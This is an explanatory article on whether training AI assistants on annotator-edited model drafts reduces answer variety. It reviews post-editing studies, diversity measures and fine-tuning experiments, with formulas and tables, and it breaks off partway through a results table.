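# Does narrower training data from editing model drafts harm AI assistants?

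## What editing model drafts means, and what would count as harm

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that a developer has trained to answer requests. Part of its training material is demonstration data, which pairs prompts with example answers for the model to imitate. Developers pay annotators to prepare these answers. Annotators can write them from scratch, but they often correct or rewrite a draft that a model has produced. Editing is usually faster than writing and can catch a model's mistakes, but edited drafts tend to resemble one another more than answers written from scratch do. Whether that resemblance makes the assistant worse depends partly on how training passes it on to the assistant and partly on what people want from an assistant.

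### From base model to assistant

Developers train an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of general text. The result is the base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's (2025) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B receives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and correctly continues with George W. Bush. It then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the calendar for 2009.

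Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next, and this is where demonstration data does its work. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token. The model learns to give the example answers high probability, and it learns their proportions as well as their content. If six in ten example answers to some kind of request open with a numbered list, a model that fits the data well will open with one about six times in ten. So the mix of answers in the data matters as well as the quality of each one.

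In preference tuning, the model trains on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains the model on answers it samples itself. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes sampling 16 answers to each question and giving each a reward, which for mathematics depended mainly on whether the final result was correct. Training made an answer more likely if its reward was above the group's average and less likely if it was below. According to Lambert, SFT teaches format and basic instruction following, preference tuning mostly shapes style, and RL with checkable rewards improves performance on tasks where someone can verify the result.

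Few developers publish what happens between these stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate models for a whole model family. Its Think models reason at length before they answer and its Instruct models answer directly; both go through SFT, DPO and RL. Another variant, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to RL. Olmo 3 is especially useful here because anyone can sample answers at each stage and see where variety disappears.

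### Where edited drafts enter

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two settings in which Meta's annotators could edit model drafts. For conversations about images, they could edit an intermediate model's output into an SFT example. Meta kept replacing that model with a better one trained on the latest data, so later annotators were editing drafts from a model that had already learned from earlier edits. Any narrowing could compound this way, though Meta reported that the method increased both the volume and the quality of the data. In preference tuning, annotators could choose the better of two answers and then improve it, by hand or by giving the model feedback. This produced a ranking with the edited answer first, the chosen answer second and the rejected answer last.

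DeepSeek's annotators rewrote raw reasoning traces in a more natural, conversational style. Engineers then gave those rewrites to a language model as examples, had it rewrite more traces in the same style, and had people check the output. In this way, a few editors' taste can shape thousands of examples.

How much an editor changes varies. For *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of machine text that experts had edited, 25 annotators judged whether each answer was relevant, checked facts where necessary, removed invented material and improved the style. Their guidelines recommended changing between 20% and 40% of the answer, so most of the model's draft would normally survive. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes a more elaborate division of work. Three to five people wrote feedback on each task, and a separate pool of annotators edited the answers to fit the feedback. The drafts came from models running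 at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model pick its most probable next token every time. Two editors who start from such a draft start from the same place. (The main use of this dataset was to train models that give feedback and make edits, so it is evidence about how editing works more than about how assistants learn.)

### Measuring variety

A model can give many possible answers to a prompt, some likely and some rare. Response diversity is the spread of this distribution. Researchers can see it in a model by sampling repeatedly from the same prompt. It is harder to see in a dataset, where most prompts have only one example answer, so researchers have to ask several annotators to answer the same prompt or compare answers across similar prompts.

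Several measures recur in the research, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) applies most of them to Olmo 3. One of them is pairwise semantic distance. It turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts of similar meaning close together. The score is the average distance between all pairs of answers. It is near 0 when the answers mean the same thing and near 1 when they have nothing in common.

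The Vendi score is one estimate of the effective number of answers in a set of samples. A set of 16 answers scores 1 if they are all identical and 16 if they are all unrelated. The score is $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all the samples, divided by the number of samples.

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, in bits. An even choice between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even choice among four has 2. Researchers often compute entropy over the next token instead of over whole answers. Token-level entropy also rises when a model can word the same answer in different ways.

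The table shows how the measures behave on 16 invented samples, on the simplifying assumption that answers are either identical or completely unrelated.

| Sixteen samples | Mean pairwise distance | Effective number of answers | Entropy over answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Fifteen identical, one different | 0.13 | 1.3 | 0.34 bits |
| Two answers, eight times each | 0.53 | 2 | 1 bit |
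| Four answers, four times each | 0.80 | 4 | 2 bits |

Rare answers barely affect any of these scores. But for someone who needs an unusual idea or holds a minority view, the difference between the first two rows may matter most.

Counting distinct words is a poor substitute for measuring differences in meaning. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's but more similar in meaning. The score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

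Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It depends on how varied the answers are as well as how often they are correct. For example, one model might solve every problem in a set half the time, at random, while another gives one fixed answer to each problem and is right on half of them. Both score 50% with one attempt. With four attempts, the first reaches about 94% and the second stays at 50%.

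Training can usefully reduce variety by removing errors. If a base model gives eight correct answers to a sum and eight different wrong ones, training that makes all sixteen correct will remove most of the variety. Karouzos and colleagues separate this error removal from narrowing among correct answers by computing semantic distance over all the samples and then over only the correct ones. Any fall that remains among the correct answers is real narrowing. The method needs answers that a program can check, which six of their fifteen tasks had, so it doesn't work for a poem or a piece of advice.

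### The four links

For edited drafts to do harm through sameness, four things have to be true together:

1. Editing narrows the data. Edited drafts resemble one another more than answers written from scratch for the same prompts.
2. Narrow data narrows the model. After SFT, the model's own answers vary less than they would have with the other data.
3. Later training does not erase the difference.
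4. Someone is worse off because of what remains.

There is direct evidence that editing narrows the data, but it is less certain that narrower data harms the assistant. A base model already has a great deal of variety, and SFT on somewhat narrower examples might leave much of it in place. Preference tuning and RL could then erase any difference between a model trained on edited drafts and one trained on more varied data, either by restoring variety to the narrower model or by reducing both to the same level. Even a difference that survives all of this may be harmless if the model has only lost extra ways of phrasing the same fact.

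Each of these claims should be tested by comparing edited drafts with answers written from scratch. Other comparisons are easier to find. Comparing a finished assistant with its base model measures the effect of all the later training at once, and the base model's variety includes rambling like that in Lambert's example. Comparing edited drafts with unedited ones tests whether an editor's time is worth paying for. *Fine-tuning with HED-IT* (2024) made that comparison with Italian dialogues and found that editing led to better models, though larger models gained less. This result is useful to a developer whose only alternative is raw model output, but it doesn't show how well models would have done with dialogues written from scratch.

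Edited drafts can be compared with answers written from scratch either on the same prompts or for the same money. Using the same prompts isolates the effect of editing, while using the same budget is closer to the choice a developer faces. If editing an answer takes half as long as writing one, the same budget covers twice as many prompts, and the extra prompts add variety. Editing could then do worse than writing from scratch on the same prompts but better on the same budget.

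Annotators who agree to write from scratch may use a model anyway. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed model-written answers, and about a third of those 44 named high similarity between different workers' answers as one of the signs. These figures count researchers, so they don't show what share of answers was affected. Earlier work cited in the paper estimates that 30–40% of crowdworkers rely on models for writing. Professional annotators under supervision may behave differently. But if a third of the text in an experiment's from-scratch answers secretly comes from a model, the experiment will probably underestimate how much editing narrows the training data.

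### One answer or many

A careful reader could notice some losses from a single answer. An explanation may drop a necessary caveat, or a reply may present one side of a disputed question as settled.

Other losses appear only across many answers. Suppose someone asks for a Mother's Day gift idea and the assistant suggests a spa voucher, which is a good suggestion. If the person asks five more times and gets the same suggestion each time, the assistant has become less useful to them. If a million people each ask once and all get that suggestion, each may be satisfied, and any loss falls on the gift recipients or the public. A test that grades answers one at a time would give all of these answers full marks. Much evaluation works this way, so good scores are weak evidence that nothing has been lost.

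Variety can also be lost across assistants. If several developers edit drafts from similar models, people who switch products to get a second opinion may get the same opinion again. Measuring how similar different models' answers are does not show how similar one model's answers are to each other, or vice versa.

### Which differences count

Five identical answers are a failure for some requests but not for others. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) builds on the idea of functional diversity, or differences that a user would find meaningful for the task. It sorts requests into eight categories and specifies what counts as a meaningful difference in each.

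| Kind of task | Example | Difference that counts | Can someone check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None | Yes |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer | Yes |
| Random generation | Roll a make-believe six-sided dice | Another option, as if by chance | Yes |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another solution strategy | Yes |
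| Open-ended problem or design | Design a room for comfort and low energy use | Another solution strategy | Partly |
| Encyclopedia inquiry | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective | Partly |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot, genre or setting | No |
| Advice or opinions | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another view or perspective | No |

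Judging a single answer can mislead. "Four" is a fine reply to a request to roll a die, but an assistant that gives it every time fails at the task because rolls should vary. The answer to the question about 196 should always be nine, though a student may gain from seeing two ways to reach it.

To test the scheme, Jain and colleagues had 22 annotators mark 105 pairs of answers as the same or different. Half used a general definition of a meaningful difference, and half used the definition for the relevant category. The two groups' majority verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement in ordering), so the categories seem to capture distinctions that people draw without help. The researchers then compared automatic measures with the verdicts of the group given only the general definition. Three language models acting as judges, each given the category's definition,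 reached correlations of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. Embedding distance reached 0.78 and vocabulary 0.63. These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its introduction gives slightly different ones: 0.93 for the guided judges, 0.81 for embeddings and 0.67 for vocabulary.

The advantage varies by type of question. Embedding distance scored only 0.43 on questions with one correct answer, presumably because it can treat two wordings of "Mexico" as different answers. On creative writing it scored 0.79, ahead of two of the three guided judges (0.74 and 0.67), but human annotators also agreed least about creative writing. Each category had only 15 pairs, so a few different verdicts would change these scores considerably. The study also left out problems with one solution because the annotators didn't know enough mathematics.

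The design may also make the guided judges look somewhat better than they would in ordinary use. All the answers came from one model, GPT-4o, and two of the three sampling methods prompted it for the kind of difference the scheme defines. Those pairs should be easier to sort by the scheme's definitions than pairs that differ by accident. The annotators judged only whether two answers differed, not whether they would have wanted the second one.

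## What editing changes in the data: variety lost, quality gained

Someone writing an answer from scratch has to decide what to include, in what order and at what length, but for someone editing a draft, those decisions are already made. Editors mostly look for mistakes, so they tend to leave conventional openings and predictable examples in place.

### How much of a draft survives

The editors who worked on *Beemo* were advised to change 20–40% of an answer, but they changed 70% on average, according to an automatic comparison of the texts before and after editing. Some said that the limit was hard to keep to and that rewriting a whole section could work better than repairing parts of it, especially in summaries and open-ended writing. The researchers found that even heavily edited answers kept their core content, so the share of changed words is a poor guide to how far an editor has moved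 from the model's ideas.

The draft's influence is easier to see in length. The prompts came from a dataset that already had human-written answers, so all three versions exist for each prompt. The table gives each version's average length in tokens.

| Kind of request | Human answer | Model draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a supplied text | 27 | 83 | 61 |
| Open question | 89 | 186 | 128 |
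| Summary | 74 | 143 | 98 |
| Rewriting | 241 | 250 | 243 |
| Open-ended writing | 226 | 306 | 278 |

In every category, the editors shortened the drafts, but the edited versions were still longer than what people wrote without a draft.

The rules of an editing project can keep editors closer to the draft. *HelpSteer3* required editors to follow other people's written feedback and classed changes based on an editor's own opinion as bad edits. This probably made the edits more reliable, but it also removed most of the editor's chance to add something personal. Average length changed by less than 100 characters except in coding, where editors added comments and handled extra cases. A model trained on these edits often returned the draft unchanged. The researchers suspected that it had learned to copy the draft because human edits keep most of the draft's tokens, so copying gets most tokens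 right.

Both projects left out drafts that needed no changes and drafts that needed a complete rewrite, so their figures cover only drafts that needed some editing. A developer who keeps good drafts as they are will end up with more of the model's own text than these figures suggest.

A draft's wording can survive a competent edit. In *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022), 18 professional translators put the same English documents into six languages, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a machine translation. For the sentence "Inland waterways can be a good theme to base a holiday around," the machine's Italian version used *fondare*, a verb for founding something such as a city. The editor replaced the faulty phrase with *su cui basare* ("on which to base") and left every other word alone. The translator who worked from scratch wrote that waterways could be *un ottimo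 punto di partenza*, an excellent starting point, for organizing a holiday. Both versions are good Italian, but only the edited one keeps the machine's "good theme". Editors don't always keep this much of the draft, and the Vietnamese editor replaced nearly the whole sentence.

Human editors also leave much of the text unchanged. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), they changed 52.2% of the segments in drafts by human translators, while language models doing the same job changed between 87% and 99%. A developer who uses a model as the editor to save money may therefore lose much of the variety that a human editor would have kept.

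### Translation: a smaller vocabulary and fewer errors

The most careful comparisons come from translation, where researchers can have the same text translated from scratch and by editing a machine draft. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) divided the number of different words in each translation by its total number of words. In all six comparisons, which covered five language directions, this ratio was lower for edited translations than for translations from scratch, by 1.2% to 4.8%, and lower still for raw machine translations, by 2.9% to 10.9%. Toral attributes this to translation systems favoring the most common solutions. Editors put some variety back, but the draft has already suggested a wording to them.

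Two of his three datasets have flaws. In one, the people who translated from scratch may have been volunteers while professionals did the editing. In another, the from-scratch translators worked from a Czech original, while the machines worked from a translation of it. The third dataset, 1,000 sentences of Chinese news that professionals translated into English both from scratch and by editing machine drafts, showed the largest gap, 4.8%, so the flaws probably don't explain the result.

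The loss is hard to see in any one text. In an earlier study that Toral cites, translation students and other participants could not pick out the edited translations, and neither could a classifier trained on 55 features of the texts. Toral attributed the loss to the translation systems rather than to editing itself, which implies that more varied drafts would produce more varied edits. He counted words rather than meanings, and he left for later work whether two edited versions of one text are more alike than two independent translations.

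*Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues at Google, 2024) comes closer to that question. It compares 11 ways of producing translations, using 460 English passages translated into German and 1,175 Chinese sentences translated into English. Resemblance is scored by shared words and phrases, with identical texts getting 100. After a person edited the best system's drafts, the edited versions scored 81 against the originals in German and 84 in English. For a middling system, the scores were 70 and 68. Versions that started from the same draft stayed alike, whether a person or a model edited them. Versions that started from different machine drafts also resembled one another more than they resembled anything that began with a human translation.

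So editors kept more of a draft when it was better. The Google study used only drafts by systems from 2023 or earlier, and today's models make fewer mistakes. If the pattern holds, equally careful editors now change less of the model's text, and edited data has become more accurate and more uniform.

A model trained on edited drafts can also learn the features of the original drafts that editing leaves in place. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), fine-tuning a model on edited translations also made the original machine drafts more probable, although the model had never been trained on them.

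The Google study also measured the quality gained from editing. Expert raters marked the errors in each translation, and a formula turned their marks into a score, where lower is better. Costs in the table cover only human work and are relative to a new translation.

| Method | English–German | Chinese–English | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human translation | 3.79 | 2.05 | 1 |
| New human translation, then human editing | 3.53 | 1.91 | 1.6 |
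| New human translation, then model editing | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1 |
| Best machine draft, unedited | 3.30 | 2.22 | not given |
| Best machine draft, then human editing | 2.98 | 1.87 | 0.6 |
| Middling machine draft, then human editing | 3.83 | 2.23 | not given |
| Original human reference | 2.80 | 5.63 | not given |

Editing the best system's drafts beat new human translation in both language pairs, for about 60% of the cost. Google kept its actual costs confidential and assumed the 60% figure based on earlier studies and its own statistics. The advantage depends on the draft. In German, the best machine draft was already better than the new human translation before editing. Editing the middling system's drafts gave no advantage in either language pair.

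The last row of the table shows the original references, which are human translations from a 2023 translation competition. In German they scored 2.80, slightly better than the edited drafts, though both were in the top statistical group. In English they scored 5.63, the worst of all 11 methods. The two sets of human translations differ from each other by more than the new translations differ from the edited drafts. So the choice of writers may matter more than whether they write or edit, and an experiment that compares edited drafts with the work of weak writers will make editing look better than it is.

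The table also includes the reverse of the usual order, in which a person writes and a model corrects. This option had the lowest error score in German and tied for the lowest in English. It saves no human labor, but each text begins with a person's choices, though the model may overwrite some of them. In German, texts corrected by a model had a similarity of 72 to the human original, compared with 95 for texts corrected by a person. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes a similar effect in human-written solutions to reasoning problems. The researchers told models to keep the original text and only insert reasoning steps, but the models returned shorter, tidier solutions. Fine-tuning on these solutions improved accuracy slightly, which the researchers attributed to their more consistent structure. In that case, the loss of variety may itself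 have been useful.

Editing can remove less variety from translations than from answers to a question like "What makes a good teacher?", because translators of the same text can differ only in how they express its content, while people answering the question can also differ in what they say.

### Where the sameness comes from

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to write argumentative essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as what students most need to learn at school. Each writer worked under three conditions: alone, with suggestions from GPT-3 (a base model), and with suggestions from InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback). When working with a model, writers pressed a key to see five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The experiment produced 100 essays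 in each condition.

To compare ideas as well as wording, the researchers had a language model reduce each essay to its key points, then measured how much the lists for the same topic overlapped. The average overlap was 0.1536 for essays written alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than those written alone. At one similarity threshold for treating two points as the same, 94% of key points were unique when people wrote alone, 93% with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT.

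Writers relied on the two models about equally, accepting a suggestion roughly 70% of the times they asked and taking about a third of the final text from the model. But InstructGPT's five suggestions were more alike than GPT-3's, and so were the points it contributed to the essays. The writers' own phrasing stayed as varied as when they worked alone, and their own points were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. The added similarity therefore came from InstructGPT's text rather than from writers imitating it.

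This fits Toral's view that the draft is the source of the problem. It also suggests that full drafts should narrow the data more than suggestions do, because the model supplies all of the initial text instead of a third of it. The experiment can't confirm this, since nobody edited a full draft. The effect was small, about an 8% rise in overlap, and both models are several generations old. Drafts from a base model might preserve more variety, but editors would have to repair more of them.

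### Writing from scratch has its own habits

Annotators who write in bulk usually write correct examples, but many settle into a few quick patterns. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, tried to avoid this for a task in which a program decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They started with a large dataset written by crowdworkers and picked out examples that were ambiguous to a trained classifier. GPT-3 then wrote new examples with the same patterns of reasoning. An automatic filter kept the ones likely to be most ambiguous, and crowdworkers labeled these and could revise them.

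Crowdworkers revised only 3.54% of the final examples. Classifiers trained on this dataset still beat those trained on the original, which was four times as large, in all eight outside tests. The researchers kept revisions small because they worried that editors who were free to change more would bring back the old patterns. The improvement probably came mostly from how they selected examples for the model to imitate, so the result is weak evidence about editing itself. It does show that model-written material can be the better training data when someone chooses it for the patterns that people neglect.

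Crowdworkers make a similar trade when they use models for writing tasks. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), those who used a model on a summarization task wrote summaries that were good but much alike. Researchers cut model use by about half by asking workers not to use models and disabling copy and paste. But some of the variety in human answers comes from people leaving out different things. When researchers asked workers not to use models, the summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

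### Models trained on edited text

*Fine-tuning with HED-IT* examines a model trained on edited data. The researchers collected 9,301 Italian dialogues: excerpts from film scripts, ChatGPT's rewrites of such excerpts, and dialogues generated entirely by ChatGPT. Two master's students in computational linguistics edited them. Their instructions for the ChatGPT-generated dialogues were to cut redundant turns and repeated stock phrases, tone down the constant politeness, and reword the standard endings.

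These instructions worked. The repetition rate, which measures how often short runs of words recur within 1,000-word stretches, fell from 3.79 to 2.97 across the dataset and from 4.77 to 3.59 in the dialogues ChatGPT had generated. Even after editing, the ChatGPT dialogues were well above the unedited film excerpts, which had a rate of 2.60, although film dialogue may be less repetitive because it is a different genre.

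Editing also changed the mix of sources. The students deleted 56% of the film excerpts, many of which made no sense without the pictures, but only 2% of ChatGPT's dialogues. ChatGPT's share of the dataset rose from 36% to 45%. Editors can easily tidy fluent model text and discard awkward human text, so they can increase the share of model-written text in a dataset even while making the sentences less repetitive.

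One annotator also wrote dialogues from scratch, completing 17 an hour compared with 39 when editing. The dialogues written from scratch were shorter, so editing produced nearly four times as many tokens per hour. These figures are rough because they come from only one person.

The researchers then fine-tuned three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on unedited dialogues and, separately, on the same number of edited ones. Each model continued 100 dialogues from their first two turns, and the researchers cut off each continuation where it began to repeat itself. Human raters used five-point scales to score how likely each result was to be machine-written and how understandable it was. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the model trained on unedited dialogues and the second is for the model trained on edited ones.

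| Model size (parameters) | Repetition rate | Seems machine-written | Understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 1.53 → 1.43 | 4.24 → 4.14 | 2.99 → 2.98 |
| 6.9 billion | 2.02 → 1.71 | 4.04 → 3.89 | 3.43 → 3.38 |
| 12 billion | 1.49 → 1.78 | 4.08 → 3.93 | 3.45 → 3.49 |

Training on edited dialogues lowered repetition in the two smaller models and raised it in the largest. (The paper's text describes a drop for the largest model, but its figures show a rise both before and after the circular endings were cut.) All three models sounded slightly more natural, and understandability hardly changed. The models trained on edited data also had better perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next turn of a dialogue. But the researchers tested each model on the kind of dialogue it was trained on, so part of that gain may only mean that edited dialogues are easier to predict.

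About 17% of the dialogues in the unedited training set were ones the students had deleted as not worth fixing, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out bad dialogues rather than from editing the rest.

None of this can show that editing causes harm, because no model was trained on dialogues written from scratch. The smallest model's repetition rate fell to 1.43 with edited data. Training on from-scratch dialogues might have brought it to 1.2, which would mean editing reduced variety, or to 1.6, which would mean editing helped. The experiment also measured repeated phrases and didn't compare several answers to the same prompt.

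*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared human and model answers to the same prompts but didn't test edited drafts. The human answers came from Dolly, a public set of about 15,000. On a 100-point scale of variety in wording, the human answers scored 89.15 and the model answers 79.60. On a scale of variety in meaning that runs to 1, they scored 0.97 and 0.95. Some of the gap in wording may come from length, since the model answers were three times as long. Llama models fine-tuned on the human answers produced the text that was least predictable to the original Llama, and fine-tuning on answers from several models led to less predictable text than fine-tuning on answers from one. Edited drafts would presumably fall between the human and the model answers, as they did in Toral's translations.

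No published experiment seems to have trained one assistant on edited answers and another on answers written from scratch to the same prompts. The closest is an older study of a different task. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages either unaided or with model suggestions they could accept, change or reject. The researchers then trained question-answering models on 2,000 examples from each group.

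With the model's most probable suggestions, the typical time per question fell by about a third, from 57.2 to 37.5 seconds. Models trained on the assisted questions scored almost the same on a standard test as models trained on unaided ones (85.5 and 85.7). They scored slightly lower on three sets of deliberately difficult questions (41.8, 25.3 and 20.3, compared with 43.5, 28.3 and 21.1) and slightly higher on a collection of questions from other sources (53.6, compared with 52.0). The lower scores on the difficult questions could be a sign that narrower data does harm, but differences this small from single datasets of 2,000 examples may be chance.

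The choice of suggestions made a clearer difference. When Bartolo and colleagues suggested questions that an existing question-answering model got wrong, workers produced over six times as many questions that fooled that model, but nearly all the time saving disappeared. They generated the suggestions by random sampling because the usual method, searching for the most probable text, gave questions that were too alike. The models they trained could only answer by picking out a phrase from a passage, so the experiment couldn't show whether an assistant's answers would have become more uniform.

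## How narrow data narrows the model, and what later training leaves of it

A model trained on edited answers should give less varied answers than one trained on answers written from scratch, because SFT teaches a model how common each kind of answer is. Preference tuning and RL then reduce variety further, and may reduce it so much that the choice of SFT data hardly matters by the end.

### Why SFT copies the spread of its data

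Suppose annotators answer many requests for advice on changing careers, and every answer uses one of five framings, such as a step-by-step plan or a list of pros and cons. When the annotators write from scratch, the framings have shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%. When they edit drafts from a model that uses one framing most of the time, the shares are 85%, 6%, 4%, 3% and 2%. The effective number of answers is $\exp(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i)$, where $q_i$ is the share of framing $i$. It falls from about 4.3 to 1.9, even though all five framings appear in both datasets.

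If each framing counts as a single answer, the average SFT loss, known as cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i + \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to framing $i$. The first part is the entropy of the data, which training can't change. The second part is zero when the model's probabilities equal the shares in the data and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the two match. A model that used the from-scratch proportions would have a loss of 1.05 on the edited data, and switching to the edited proportions would lower it to 0.62. The loss depends only on how often each framing appears, even though the rare ones may be just as good as the common one.

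For someone who needs the rarest framing, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten answers falls from 57% to 18%. Sampling settings can widen this gap. At a temperature of 1, a model samples in proportion to its probabilities, and lower temperatures favor the likely options further. If a temperature of 0.6 applied directly to the framings, the effective number would fall from 4.3 to 3.4 with the from-scratch data and from 1.9 to about 1.1 with the edited data. (Real models apply temperature to each token, so this is only a rough guide.)

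### Why a model can end up narrower than its data

The calculation assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. In a real dataset, a rare framing may never appear. If 50 prompts are similar enough that the same five framings suit them all, a framing with an 8% share has a 1.5% chance of being absent from all 50 answers. For a framing with a 2% share, the chance is 36%.

Training can also neglect rare patterns that do appear in the data. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) name this as one of two causes of narrowing. The other is that a model forgets some of the range it acquired in pretraining as it fits a small dataset. The researchers fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, then sampled multiple answers to each prompt. The table shows how much the answers' wording overlapped, from 0 to 100,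 where higher means more alike.

| Model | Stories, before → after SFT | Short instructions, before → after SFT | Short instructions, after SFT with a modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 → 22.5 | 12.7 → 44.5 | 21.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 → 24.5 | 13.9 → 45.0 | 21.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 → 23.8 | 8.4 → 35.9 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 → 22.6 | 12.2 → 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 → 22.3 | 31.5 → 44.9 | 24.1 |
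| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 → 24.8 | 17.6 → 46.6 | 21.8 |

Overlap rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except Qwen-3-8B on stories. That model's developer had already trained it beyond the base stage, and it kept reasoning step by step when asked for a story. Standard SFT also improved the answers, which a language model acting as judge scored higher in every case.

The last column shows results from training on the same data with a different loss, which gives more weight to tokens the model predicts poorly and discourages overconfidence. Compared with standard SFT, it cut overlap on short instructions by about half, while quality fell by 0.1 to 0.3 on a five-point scale. So some of the narrowing comes from the training method, and a developer with edited drafts could get some variety back without collecting new data. The experiment is weaker evidence for the two causes Klypa and Cherednichenko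 propose, since any loss that makes a model less confident should also make its answers more varied. More variety isn't always an improvement, because another modified loss brought overlap on short instructions below 5 but lowered quality to between 2.0 and 2.6.

These comparisons are with the model before SFT, so they can't show whether a model became narrower than its training data. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares a model's comments on essays with the human comments it was fine-tuned on. Questions appeared in 27% of the human comments and 41.5% of the model's. The model exaggerated a habit in its data, but this made the mix of comments with and without questions more even. The clearer loss was in wording, where the model used a smaller and more repetitive vocabulary within each type of comment, even though the same fine-tuning made its teaching strategies more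 varied.

Even a short shared opening may reduce variety in the rest of the answer. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. It shrinks as an answer gets longer, in both base models and assistants, because the text so far limits what can follow. When Yang replaced a model's own opening with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. A model that learns to begin every answer with a draft's conventional opening will therefore have fewer ways to continue.

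### One answer per prompt or several

Most SFT datasets have one answer per prompt, so the model never sees that a prompt could have several. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, worked out when it is worth paying for more. Their starting point is that a training set is a sample, and the average loss on it is only an estimate of the average over all the prompts and answers that the developer cares about. With $N$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the variance of that estimate is

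$$\frac{V_x}{N} + \frac{V_{y|x}}{NK}$$

$V_x$ measures how much the average loss differs from one prompt to another, and $V_{y|x}$ measures how much the loss differs between answers to the same prompt. More answers per prompt reduce only the second term. New prompts reduce both, but they may cost more. If a prompt costs $C_p$ and an answer costs $C_r$, the best number of answers per prompt for a fixed budget is

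$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_{y|x}}{V_x} \cdot \frac{C_p}{C_r}}$$

Suppose $V_x$ is 1, $V_{y|x}$ is 0.75, a prompt costs 10 units and an answer costs 1. The formula gives 2.7 answers per prompt. The table shows what a budget of 2,860 units buys.

| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 220 | 0.0057 |
| 10 | 143 | 0.0075 |

These prices suit answers that a model generates cheaply. If an answer costs as much as a prompt, the formula gives 0.87, so the developer should buy one answer to each prompt and spend the rest on new prompts. An answer written by a skilled annotator usually costs more than the prompt, which strengthens the case for single answers. Editing makes answers cheaper, which raises the best number of answers per prompt, but it also makes them more alike, which lowers that number. If editing halves both the cost of an answer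 and the variance between answers, the best number stays the same.

The formula doesn't measure whether the answers are the right ones to learn from. Fifty edits of one draft would give a precise estimate of the loss on answers that resemble that draft. Amin and colleagues prove a related result for developers who generate many candidates and keep those with the highest reward. If one kind of answer dominates the top scores, a larger pool of candidates makes the training data more one-sided. In their experiments, keeping the top-scoring candidates gave the highest rewards and the least varied answers, while choosing candidates at random kept the original proportions. Always editing a model's most probable draft likely introduces a similar bias, and collecting more edits of the same draft wouldn't remove it.

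They tested the formula by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one answer per prompt and then on two, chosen at random. This table shows the loss on answers the model had not seen in training. The third column assumes a prompt costs ten times as much as an answer.

| Dataset | $V_{y\mid x}/V_x$ | Best number of answers | Loss with one answer → two | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 1.10 | 3.3 | 0.792 → 0.712 | 10.1% |
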